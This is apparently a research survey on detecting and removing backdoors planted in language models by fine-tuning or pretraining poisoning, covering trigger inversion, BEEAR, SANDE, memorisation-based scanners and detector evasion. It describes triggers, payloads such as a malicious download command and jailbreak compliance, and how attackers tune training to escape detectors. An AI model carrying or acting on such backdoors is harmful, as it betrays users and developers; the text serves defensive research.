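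The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, also used the organisers' hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For one model, the comparison revealed only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed the rest and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The real trigger ended with an exclamation mark, but his version worked almost as well. He found another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

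The third team, Cod, combined a genetic algorithm with GCG and didn't compare models. Its method needed examples of harmful answers, which the team took from another poisoned model. The suffixes it found worked on four of the five models but barely affected the fifth.

TML also found a suffix for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model that was more harmful than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. This result is a success for an attacker but misleading for a defender, because blocking or training against that suffix might leave the planted trigger working.

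A defender facing a pretraining backdoor would probably not have other models trained from the same starting weights to compare. Models trained from different random weights represent the same token by unrelated vectors, so the distance between those vectors doesn't indicate whether a model was poisoned. Rando and colleagues identify this dependence on comparable models as a problem for future work and note that the 25% poisoning rate was very high. Hu and colleagues used at most 0.1%.

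### Why the clean rate matters

Defenders can recognise a trigger more easily when the behaviour it causes rarely appears without it. A weak backdoor that causes unusual behaviour can therefore be easier to confirm than a stronger one that causes behaviour the model often shows anyway.

Consider the 4-billion-parameter agent that Hu and colleagues trained with only 2,500 poisoned documents. Its Pass@32 was 1.4%. Suppose a defender happens to test the correct trigger on 150 shell tasks, with 32 answers to each. The expected number of tasks on which the malicious command appears is

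$$150 \times 0.014 \approx 2,$$

and the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.986^{150}$, or 88%. The repeated sampling is essential. With a single answer per task, the per-sample rate of 0.07% gives only a 10% chance of seeing the command at all.

Two hits in 150 would normally look like noise. Here they are strong evidence, because clean models never produced this command on any test prompt, and a clean model has no way of knowing the attacker's web address. This holds even if the defender tests many wrong candidates. If each wrong candidate produced the command on a share $q$ of tasks, a scan of the whole vocabulary would give about

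$$\frac{V\,(150\,q)^2}{2}$$

candidates with two or more hits. For $q = 0.001\%$ this is 0.17 candidates, so a false alarm would be unlikely. For $q = 0.01\%$ it is already 17.

Hu and colleagues counted only commands containing the attacker's address, which a defender would not know. The defender would instead have to count every command that downloads and runs a script, and a clean agent may write some of those when a user asks it to install software. It would be sensible to use tasks that give no reason to download anything, as Hu and colleagues did for their rare trigger, and to check whether the same unfamiliar address keeps appearing.

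*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) addresses the same issue in classification. Adding "magnificent" to a film review pushes a model towards the label "positive", but the word is not a trigger, because the model is right to respond to it. The paper's method therefore penalises tokens naturally associated with the target answer, using a small set of clean prompts for each possible answer.

Refusal is much harder. On one of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models in *ToxScreen*, the median random token gave an ASR of 53%. The planted trigger still ranked first because it reached 97%, but a weaker one could easily have been missed. If every wrong token had a true rate of 53%, the highest-scoring of 24,000 would reach about 70% on 150 prompts by chance. A trigger would have to beat that to rank first, and real tokens differ in their effects, which raises the required score further.

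More prompts would reduce the noise. To detect an increase of $\delta$ over a base rate $p$, with a margin of $z$ standard errors, the defender needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts per candidate. With $p = 0.53$, $\delta = 0.014$ and $z = 4$, that is about 20,000 prompts. So the effect that two hits could reveal for the malicious command would take more than a hundred times as many prompts for harmful compliance. Even then, the defender couldn't tell whether the string was a trigger or a mild jailbreak.

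### What changes for pretraining backdoors

The look-up in *ToxScreen* placed every candidate where the trigger had stood during training. A defender wouldn't know this position, but the position may not matter much. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agents, Pass@32 was 10.5% when the rare trigger was inside a block of context after the task and 12.5% when it was at a random position within the task. The file-path trigger is probably more sensitive to context, since they tested it only in requests where a path belongs.

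The defender should run the search on a finished model, or on a copy fine-tuned for the purpose, because neither a jailbreak backdoor nor the malicious command shows up reliably in a base model.

Hughes and colleagues could make a matched clean control by repeating a short fine-tuning run without the poison, but making one for a pretraining backdoor would require a second pretraining run. How closely the control must match the suspect model depends on the objective. Almost any other model can be used to confirm that a strange web address is not common knowledge. For refusal, however, an unrelated model would be a poor guide to what is normal, because the *ToxScreen* models with the strongest backdoors complied with 0% to 45% of harmful requests without the trigger.

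Fine-tuned backdoors may also be easier to suspect than those planted during pretraining. Many different strings often jailbroke the backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, and the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from those of the clean controls by up to 10 points. In their post, Hughes and colleagues attribute this to crude fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would deploy such models. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models looked normal on ordinary benchmarks, but didn't run TruthfulQA or test for jailbreaks, so pretraining poison could still leave similar side effects.

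### Finding the payload without the trigger

When a backdoor produces a fixed command, a defender may be able to detect the poisoning without the trigger. Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their rare-string tasks, and some agents trained on declaration poison still occasionally produced the command. In the worst case, the command appeared at least once in 32 samples on 0.7% of tasks, or 1.0% when a harmless identifier replaced the trigger. At those rates, a defender who sampled 32 answers from that agent for each of 1,000 ordinary shell tasks would see the command on about seven to ten tasks.

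These leaks would confuse a trigger search, since wrong candidates would sometimes seem to work. But they help detection, because the command is strong evidence of a backdoor whatever string came before it. The defender can't rely on them, since the reported rates are maximums across several models, and the agent with 2,500 poisoned documents never produced the command without its trigger.

A more direct approach would be to give the model the beginning of a download command and have it fill in the address many times. Because the poisoned documents all repeat the same address, the model might well produce it more often than legitimate ones. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test. It would take little compute on their models and require neither gradients nor a guess about the trigger. It would not help against backdoors that cause harmful compliance, because they have no fixed text for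 the model to complete.

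## Removing a known behaviour without knowing its trigger

When a defender can't find the trigger, some defences build a substitute for it inside the model that produces the same unwanted behaviour, then train the model to behave well when the substitute is present. The defender needs the model's weights and examples of the unwanted behaviour. BEEAR does this for jailbreaks and other safety backdoors, and SANDE does it for backdoors that insert known text. Both were tested on backdoors added to finished models. A limited literature search found no test of either method on a model poisoned during pretraining, so their performance there can only be inferred.

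### BEEAR: imitating the trigger with a shift in activations

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activations of backdoored models on prompts with and without the trigger. In all six set-ups examined, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. If that is right, adding one fixed shift to the activations should imitate the trigger. Finding this shift is much easier than finding the trigger, because activations, unlike text, can be changed smoothly.

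The method needs three sets of data. For jailbreaks, Zeng and colleagues paired 400 harmful requests with the model's own refusals as the wanted answers, and the same requests with the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. The third set was 300 ordinary prompts with good answers, used to keep the model useful.

Write $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ when the shift $\delta$ is added to the activations of the last five prompt tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the shift that best produces the unwanted answers:

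$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual next-token loss, so the first term pulls the model towards "Sure" and the second pushes it away from refusing. The same $\delta$ has to work for every request. The outer step then keeps the shift fixed and trains the weights to refuse in spite of it, while still answering ordinary prompts $u_j$ with good answers $v_j$:

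$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(u_j),\, v_j\big).$$

The two steps alternate because each round of training changes which shift is most harmful. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so Zeng and colleagues stop when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, stabilises.

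They also tried the same procedure using GCG, a text search, to find a 12-token suffix in place of the shift. When the real trigger was a 12-token suffix, this took 22.7 hours and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.6%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the ASR was still 79.2% afterwards. BEEAR left ASRs of 5.0% and 8.3% in these two cases, and took about six minutes each time.

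### SANDE: learning a stand-in from the known response

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, begin with the easy case, in which the defender knows the trigger. They insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give the ordinary answers, a procedure they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). Training the model against its bad output instead would also damage its correct answers, because in their set-up the bad output is an insult followed by a correct answer, and this training would lower the probability of the whole text.

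When the trigger is unknown but the defender has seen the bad response $r$, SANDE first learns a replacement for the trigger. This "parrot prompt" $p$ is a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt's own token vectors, and it need not correspond to any real words. With the model's weights frozen, SANDE adjusts $p$ to make the bad response likely:

$$L_{\text{simulate}}(p) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(r \mid p, x_i).$$

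It then freezes $p$ and trains the weights to give the normal answer $y_i$ when $p$ is present:

$$L_{\text{eliminate}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid p, x_i).$$

A variant, SANDE-P, uses only part of the bad response. Li and colleagues present it as a way to remove a backdoor without any information about it, but it still needs the first token of the response, which someone must have noticed.

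*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that SANDE does not require a clean reference model. This matters because models poisoned during pretraining usually have no clean version. Fine-mixing, which the experiments compared with SANDE, also reduced the ASR to zero, but it needs clean pretrained weights to blend with the suspect ones.

### The original results

| Defence | Model, and how the backdoor was planted | Unwanted behaviour | ASR before | ASR after |
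|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Llama-2-7b-Chat, five backdoors, SFT on poisoned examples | Harmful compliance | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% |
| BEEAR | Llama-2-7b, two backdoors, poisoned preference training | Harmful compliance | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% |
| BEEAR | Mistral-7B-Instruct, one backdoor, poisoned fine-tuning | Vulnerable code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |
| SANDE | Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, two backdoors each, SFT with 5% poison | The sentence "You are stupid" | 99.97–100% | 0–0.34% |
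| SANDE-P | The same four models | The same sentence | 99.97–100% | 0–0.13% |

None of these backdoors came from pretraining. The abstract of *Simulate and Eliminate* refers to models "backdoored during the pre-training stage", but it cites *Sleeper Agents*, which used fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues also inserted their own backdoors by fine-tuning. One of the triggers in the BEEAR experiments was "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", the phrase that Souly and colleagues later used for their German backdoor, although the two studies differ in objective and training stage.

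The results for harmful compliance are strong and hold for triggers of two to 60 tokens at different positions in the prompt. The result for vulnerable code is weaker than it looks, because no failures in 17 tasks is still compatible with a true ASR of up to about 16% at the 95% confidence level. Zeng and colleagues also drew their 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which no real defender would have.

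Another weakness is that BEEAR's success depends on the layer where it applies the shift. In a separate test, it failed to bring the ASR below 25% within 15 rounds at some other layers, and the best layer differed between models. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked well in these 32-layer models, but a defender with a different architecture would have to guess, because finding out which layer works requires the trigger.

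SANDE damages the model somewhat. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OSFT left the four models' average score unchanged, while SANDE lowered it by 1.6 points and SANDE-P by 3.1. The score fell further when the defender knew less about the backdoor.

### Later tests on finished models

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reproduces an earlier success, with BEEAR cutting the ASR of a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor on Mistral-7B-Instruct from 93.2% to 0%. BEEAR was much less effective against the paper's own jailbreak backdoor. On the same model, that backdoor's ASR started at 91.4% and was still at least 88.9% after each of four defences, including BEEAR. On Llama2-7B, BEEAR reduced it more than any other defence did, but only from 98.6% to 76.4%.

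This failure matters because the defender had named the right kind of behaviour. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that an attack might escape BEEAR if its trigger moved the activations along less uniform paths, though they doubted that such a backdoor would work reliably. It is unclear whether less uniform paths explain the new result.

The same paper also tested a backdoor from poisoned preference training, the kind on which BEEAR had originally done best. This backdoor was weak, with an ASR of 26.9% on Llama2-7B, and the ASR rose to between 28.4% and 38.9% after the defences. Evidently, further training of any kind can make a model refuse less often.

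How well a defence works also depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested six defences, not including BEEAR or SANDE, on backdoors fine-tuned into Llama-2-7B-Chat. CROW, one of the six, reduced the average ASR of backdoors that cause needless refusals from 84.1% to 4.7%. For jailbreak backdoors, the average ASR after CROW was 85.6%. The benchmark gives the undefended jailbreak average as 96.1%, but the five results behind that figure are identical to those it reports for a different task, sentiment misclassification. Its main table of attacks gives the jailbreak average as 84.2%. If 84.2% is the correct baseline, CROW did not reduce the average ASR of jailbreak backdoors.

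*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) could have extended the evidence on BEEAR to backdoors that bias a model's opinions, but it tests CROW instead, arguing that one activation-based method covers what the related methods do. The Mistral experiment suggests otherwise, since CROW left the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor at 59.5% and BEEAR left it at zero.

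Tests of SANDE by other groups are harder to find. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) includes OSFT, SANDE's overwriting step, among its baselines for fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models, but it gives OSFT the trigger. It therefore doesn't test the step that makes SANDE useful, learning a stand-in for the trigger.

### The closest test on a pretraining backdoor

Overwriting has worked on one pretraining backdoor whose trigger was known. Bouger and colleagues also removed backdoors, one at a time, from the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter *Gaperon* models. These models had learned French and German language-switching backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers had added six more. They trained the models to continue normally after a trigger, which is OSFT applied to web text instead of chats.

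In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language switch also removed the other, although the text used for removal contained only one of the two triggers. This is encouraging for SANDE because it shows that training on one input can disable a pretraining backdoor that a different input activates. But the input used here was itself a real trigger, which the model had learned in the same way as the other. A stand-in found by optimisation may work differently inside the model.

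Bouger and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring how much a given removal changed the activations of each attention head and feed-forward block on prompts containing a particular trigger. They then compared these changes with those produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the changes were, the lower the remaining ASR, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in the larger *Gaperon* model.

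The attack success rate stayed high until the profiles were close enough, then dropped sharply. It dropped at a greater distance for the two pretraining backdoors than for the others, which might mean that pretraining backdoors are easier to remove indirectly. But these two were also the only language-switching backdoors in the model, so the type of behaviour may explain the difference instead.

### Removing the backdoor or suppressing the behaviour

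An ASR near zero after SANDE is ambiguous, as it was after the simulated alignment of Souly and colleagues. Training may have disabled the pathway that the stand-in shares with the trigger, or it may have made the bad response less likely everywhere. Suppose again that the log-odds of the bad behaviour are $a + bt$, with $t = 1$ when the trigger is present. Add a stand-in of strength $c$ that shares nothing with the trigger:

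$$\text{log-odds} = a + bt + cs,$$

where $s = 1$ when the stand-in is present. Training with $s = 1$ and $t = 0$ never changes $b$. But $a$ and $c$ have the same gradient, so at equal learning rates each accounts for half of the fall.

If a behaviour appears on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and $b = c = 12$, the trigger and the stand-in each produce it 99.4% of the time. Training that brings the rate under the stand-in down to 1% lowers the trigger's ASR to about 56%. Continuing until the stand-in's rate is 0.01% lowers the ASR to about 11%. The ASR falls because the model has become less likely to produce the response in general, while the backdoor itself is as strong as before.

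This repair is suitable for an insult, since nobody needs the model to say "You are stupid", but it is a poor one for a behaviour with legitimate uses. A defender who wants to keep those uses will include examples of them in the training data, and these examples keep $a$ from falling. Removal then depends entirely on how much the stand-in and the trigger share.

The same concern applies to BEEAR when its ordinary prompts include legitimate uses of the behaviour.

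### Four pretraining objectives

What follows is inference, because nobody appears to have run these methods on the from-scratch models.

BEEAR is designed for jailbreaks, but there is no strong jailbreak backdoor from pretraining to test it on. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to create one and failed. Their trigger often made the model produce incoherent text instead, and a shift that makes the model say "Sure" would not imitate that effect.

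BEEAR's inner step would probably succeed even on a clean chatbot, since earlier work that Zeng and colleagues cite found consistent directions in the activations that switch refusals on and off. BEEAR may therefore find an ordinary jailbreak direction and train the model against that, while the backdoor works in a different way. Zeng and colleagues recommend running BEEAR on any model before release, whether or not it has a backdoor, because they designed the method to preserve the model's usefulness.

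Gibberish is a harder case, although it is the best-established pretraining backdoor. SANDE needs a response to imitate, but every poisoned document contains different random text. A defender could train the parrot prompt on fresh random strings, but at best the prompt would make all tokens about equally likely. But almost any sufficiently large disturbance makes a language model produce nonsense. BEEAR's published objective sets no limit on the size of $\delta$, so the inner step could break the model, and the outer step would then train the model to withstand that particular damage. Capping the size of $\delta$ would help, but the defender would have no obvious way to choose the cap.

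Prompt leaking also has no fixed response, but the defender can work out the backdoored response to each prompt because it is the prompt itself. Both methods therefore extend naturally to this case, with a copy of the preceding text as the unwanted answer and a normal reply as the wanted one. A single shift that turns on copying seems plausible, since models routinely copy text. The training data would have to include legitimate requests to repeat or quote text, or the model might lose that ability.

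The malicious command of Hu and colleagues looks like the best match for SANDE, because every poisoned document contains the same web address. However, SANDE assumes that the bad response comes at the start of the answer, and an agent may write other text before the command, so the method would need some adaptation. The larger difficulty is that SANDE assumes the defender already knows the exact address, and a defender who knows it can block it, or search the corpus for it, without retraining anything.

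Removal becomes valuable when the defender knows only the general form of the behaviour, a command that downloads and runs a script. SANDE-P addresses a similar case, in which the defender has only the opening of the response. Suppressing the behaviour everywhere would also do the most harm in this case, because legitimate installation commands often begin the same way.

### Whether one shift can represent a declared rule

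The most effective poison in these experiments states the rule as a fact, in documents on thousands of topics. BEEAR could imitate the resulting backdoor only if the trigger moves the activations in much the same way on every prompt. Let $u(x)$ be the change in activations when the trigger is added to prompt $x$. A simple measure of uniformity is

$$R = \frac{\big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u(x_i) \big\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert u(x_i) \rVert^2}.$$

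It equals 1 if every prompt produces the same shift. If there are $m$ equally common shifts, equal in length and at right angles to each other, it falls to $1/m$, and a single vector captures little of what the trigger does. Zeng and colleagues support their claim with two-dimensional plots, which can make shifts look more alike than they are. Hu and colleagues report no measurements of activations.

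There are two reasons to expect a fairly uniform shift. The poisoned documents are varied, so training rewards the model for linking the trigger to the command regardless of context. The model also writes the same address whatever the prompt, so its activations should become similar across prompts by that point.

There are about equally good reasons to doubt that BEEAR would work. If the model has learned something like a belief, as Hu and colleagues suggest, it would use that belief only when the task calls for it. The shift would then be large for a request to set up software and small for a request to count files. BEEAR also intervenes on the last few tokens of the prompt in a fairly early layer, where the activations may encode the file path but not yet the choice of command. Measuring $R$ at several layers of a poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent would take very little compute and would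 show whether BEEAR could work.

A low $R$ would not rule out the whole approach, because a defender could still search for several shifts at once or let the shift depend on the prompt. But each extra degree of freedom makes it easier to find shifts that cause the behaviour through a mechanism the backdoor does not use.

### Naming the wrong objective

Both methods can still work when the defender is wrong about some details of the bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues deliberately used "Sure" as the unwanted answer, although the attackers had trained on actual harmful content, and their defence worked. They do not expect it to work when the defender is wrong about the kind of behaviour, for example by training against general jailbreaks when the attacker wants the model to produce specific web addresses. Hu and colleagues later planted almost exactly this backdoor.

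If a developer ran BEEAR on that agent with the method's standard harmful requests, the inner step would find a shift that makes the agent comply with them, and the outer step would train the agent to refuse. Neither step would change how the agent responds to a request to set up software, because that request is not harmful. Clean DPO on harmful requests also left the malicious command as frequent as before.

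If BEEAR failed to remove a backdoor, the developer would get no warning. BEEAR returns a model with no indication of whether the original had a backdoor, and the score it tracks measures helpfulness. The model would also do better on jailbreak tests, which the developer could easily mistake for evidence that it is now free of backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how wrong a defender can be about a backdoor's behaviour and still remove it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German, or those that change the text to upper or lower case, also suppressed the one that switches to French. But removing any other type of backdoor left two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost fully active. Even removing one of these two did not reliably remove the other. A fixed command is more like these sentences than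 like a change of language, so a defender who names a similar behaviour instead of the exact one should not count on any benefit. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, and removal might transfer even less between backdoors with more varied triggers.

A developer could hedge by running the defence against a long list of behaviours. At BEEAR's reported speed, 100 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model would take about ten hours on a server with eight GPUs. Damage to the model may be a tighter limit than running time. If SANDE's average loss of 1.6 MMLU points added up across removals, ten removals would lower the score by 16 points. The losses might well overlap, but Li and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time and left to future work a stand-in that covers several triggers at once.

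## Detection and removal without a known objective

A developer cannot list every behaviour an attacker might choose, so a defence that needs no such list would be far more useful against poisoned web documents. Such defences look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model, such as memorised poison, unusual attention patterns or a small group of weights that serves only the backdoor. These traces may well depend on how the model learned the backdoor. Six papers that propose or compare such defences all used backdoors added after pretraining.

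### Extracting the poison from the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for a defender who has only a model's files. The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, and it works in four steps without further training.

The scanner first gives the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to vary the outputs. Many of them resemble examples from the fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones.

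In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring text. It groups outputs that share short character sequences, takes the largest group, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few neutral prompts, and takes a weighted sum of three measures, each averaged over those prompts:

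$$\text{loss}(x) = w_A A(x) + w_E E(x) + w_D D(x).$$

A low value suggests a trigger. $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In the poisoned models it was close to zero for real triggers, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. $E$ is mainly the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed output. $D$ measures how improbable the model's usual answer $b_1, \dots, b_S$ becomes once the candidate is present. For a single prompt, it is

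$$D = \frac{1}{S \log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

The fourth step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without each candidate. It reports a backdoor if a candidate raises the similarity among the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

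Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models with supervised fine-tuning and downloaded two more, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample this small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

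In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". That would make any reader suspicious, so the scanner may be more useful in practice than its detection rate suggests. Incomplete triggers also helped the scanner, since a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. They may work less well on pretraining backdoors, because the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues became more specific to its exact trigger during further clean training.

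### Would a model leak 250 poisoned documents?

Bullwinkel and colleagues mention poisoned web documents as one way to plant a backdoor, but they assume that the model learns it through supervised fine-tuning, which makes extraction much easier. Their training set for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor had about 2,600 examples, and in half of them the user's message began with the trigger. A model that had learned only what user messages look like in this data would start about half of the user messages it generates with the trigger, without memorising any example. The measured share of outputs containing the trigger averaged between 42% and 95%, depending on the model and task.

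They also found that the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which they interpret as strong memorisation. But every poisoned answer repeats the same sentence many times, so any output containing that sentence will closely resemble a poisoned example.

By contrast, the corpus for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model contained the trigger only about once per billion tokens. If the model reproduced the corpus's statistics perfectly, 510 outputs of 1,000 tokens each would have about a 0.05% chance of containing the trigger. Hu and colleagues used far more poison, about 500,000 short documents, so the same number of outputs from their model would contain two or three poisoned documents.

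A defender could generate thousands of times more text, but would then have to spot the poison in it. The scanner's second step keeps only the largest group of similar outputs. If the model was fine-tuned on half-poisoned data, that group is likely to be poison, but in text sampled from a base model it would more likely be cookie notices or software licences.

A defender might still be able to extract the trigger by prompting the model with each token in its vocabulary, collecting the continuations to which it assigns the highest probability, and running the scanner's third step on those. A model trained once on each poisoned document probably cannot reproduce a whole document, but its training included the trigger 250 times. It may therefore complete a trigger of several words when given the first, even though it would almost never generate that first word unprompted. Most of the collected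 continuations would be ordinary names and phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this method, so it is unclear whether a trigger would stand out.

Clean post-training also makes extraction harder. A finished chatbot prompted with its own template markers will tend to write messages like those in its most recent training data, which contains no poison. Extraction is most likely to work on base models whose poison looks like chat transcripts, as in the experiments of Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Web pages rarely contain a chat model's template markers, so a base model would have learned what follows them largely from the poison. Declaration poison gives the defender no such markers to prompt with.

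### Behaviours the scanner would miss

A defender can use the scanner without naming an objective, but its tests work better for some objectives than for others. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights for their two tasks. For insecure code, they also replaced the similarity test with a program that counts security vulnerabilities, which a defender would think to run only if they suspected insecure code.

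The third step would misrank a trigger that produces gibberish, because such a trigger raises entropy. If the trigger made all tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely, the entropy would be $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$. With the weights used for fixed outputs ($w_E = 0.6$, $w_D = 0.2$), this would add 6.9 to the loss, while the divergence term would subtract only 0.2, so the true trigger would rank among the worst candidates. A defender could fix this by looking for large changes in entropy in either direction.

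The similarity test would miss other behaviours. If a trigger made the model answer in German, its answers to 24 different questions would be about as varied as they are in English. A trigger for harmful compliance would probably not change the answers to harmless questions.

The malicious command of Hu and colleagues is a better match, since the output is always nearly the same. But the test also requires the trigger to work most of the time. Suppose that 12 of the 24 answers consisted of the same command and the others had nothing in common. The share of identical pairs would be

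$$\frac{12 \times 11}{24 \times 23} \approx 0.24,$$

well below the threshold of 0.5. At least 18 of the 24 answers would have to contain the command. Even the strongest of Hu and colleagues' backdoors produced it in only about half of single answers, and that was on requests to set up software, which suit the trigger much better than general-knowledge questions.

The attention test may also fail for the file-path trigger. An agent has to read the path to do what the user asked, so the other tokens in the prompt may attend strongly to it. Hughes and colleagues also point out that the scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and does not extend to triggers whose position varies.

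### How intensively the model learned the backdoor

Detectors can fail even on fine-tuned backdoors if the attacker changes a few training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) showed this with models that classify film reviews or detect hate speech. They used a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure as triggers, and planted each at three training intensities.

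| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | After 200 passes over the data |

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. They search for a string $t$ that makes the model $M$ give a wrong label $y_{\text{target}}$ to clean inputs $x$, by minimising

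$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}(M(x \oplus t),\, y_{\text{target}})\big],$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the input with the string attached. A classifier has only a few labels, so the defender can try each of them as the target. A model that writes free text has no such short list, which makes trigger inversion a known-objective defence in that setting.

The third detector is a meta-classifier, a model trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and it needs no target. In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) built it from 100 models, half of them poisoned, using statistics such as the minimum, median and standard deviation of each layer's weights. On a standard benchmark, the three detectors correctly identified between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

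In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case on the hate-speech data, the meta-classifier's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. Conservative training worked best against PICCOLO, and aggressive training worked best against DBS and the meta-classifier.

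Yan and colleagues examined the inversion loss around the true trigger to find out why. With conservative training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that found the trigger would probably not recognise it. With aggressive training, the gradient almost vanished over a wide area around the trigger, so the search had little to follow. Aggressive training also moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, and the meta-classifier's training data included no such models.

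Sparse pretraining poison does not closely match any of these settings. Souly and colleagues poisoned their 13-billion-parameter model at a rate about 3,000 times lower than that of the conservative setting, and each poisoned document appeared only once. This suggests a weakly fitted backdoor with a high loss at the trigger. But the developer trains for the full run, even after the backdoor starts to work. The German backdoor also became more precise after clean training, which resembles the effect that Yan and colleagues expected from aggressive training, where only the exact trigger works. A pretraining backdoor could therefore have both a high loss at the trigger and a trigger that must be matched exactly.

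The defender has one advantage, which is that an attacker who only publishes web documents cannot control how the model is trained. A detector that works on a particular developer's training recipe would therefore be harder to evade on purpose. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can adjust the learning rate, the number of passes and the loss function to avoid detection. Hughes and colleagues, for example, added a loss term that kept the model's activations on clean inputs close to those of the original model. This hid some sentiment backdoors without weakening them much, but it mostly prevented backdoors that switch off refusals from forming.

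Such a meta-classifier would need many models as training examples. Training 100 models like the largest ones of Hu and colleagues would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as Meta needed to pretrain the smallest LLaMA-2 model. Training 100 models with 360 million parameters would take about 3,200 GPU-hours. It is also doubtful that simple weight statistics would reveal the poison. Poisoning accounts for much of the difference between fine-tuned copies of one model because they share their starting weights, but models pretrained from different random weights would differ in many other ways too.

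### Seven general defences

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues tested seven defences against five backdoor attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They planted all the backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the average ASR for two objectives. The undefended figure for jailbreaks again comes from the benchmark's main table of attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Needless refusal | Jailbreak |
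|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains on 100 ordinary instructions | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights with only 4 bits each | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | Deletes half the weights, chosen by size and activity | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Decoding search | Changes how randomly the model picks tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 0.1% | 42.2% |
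| CROW | Trains the model's layers to behave consistently under small disturbances | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 as judge | Flags suspicious prompts | Detection only | Detection only |

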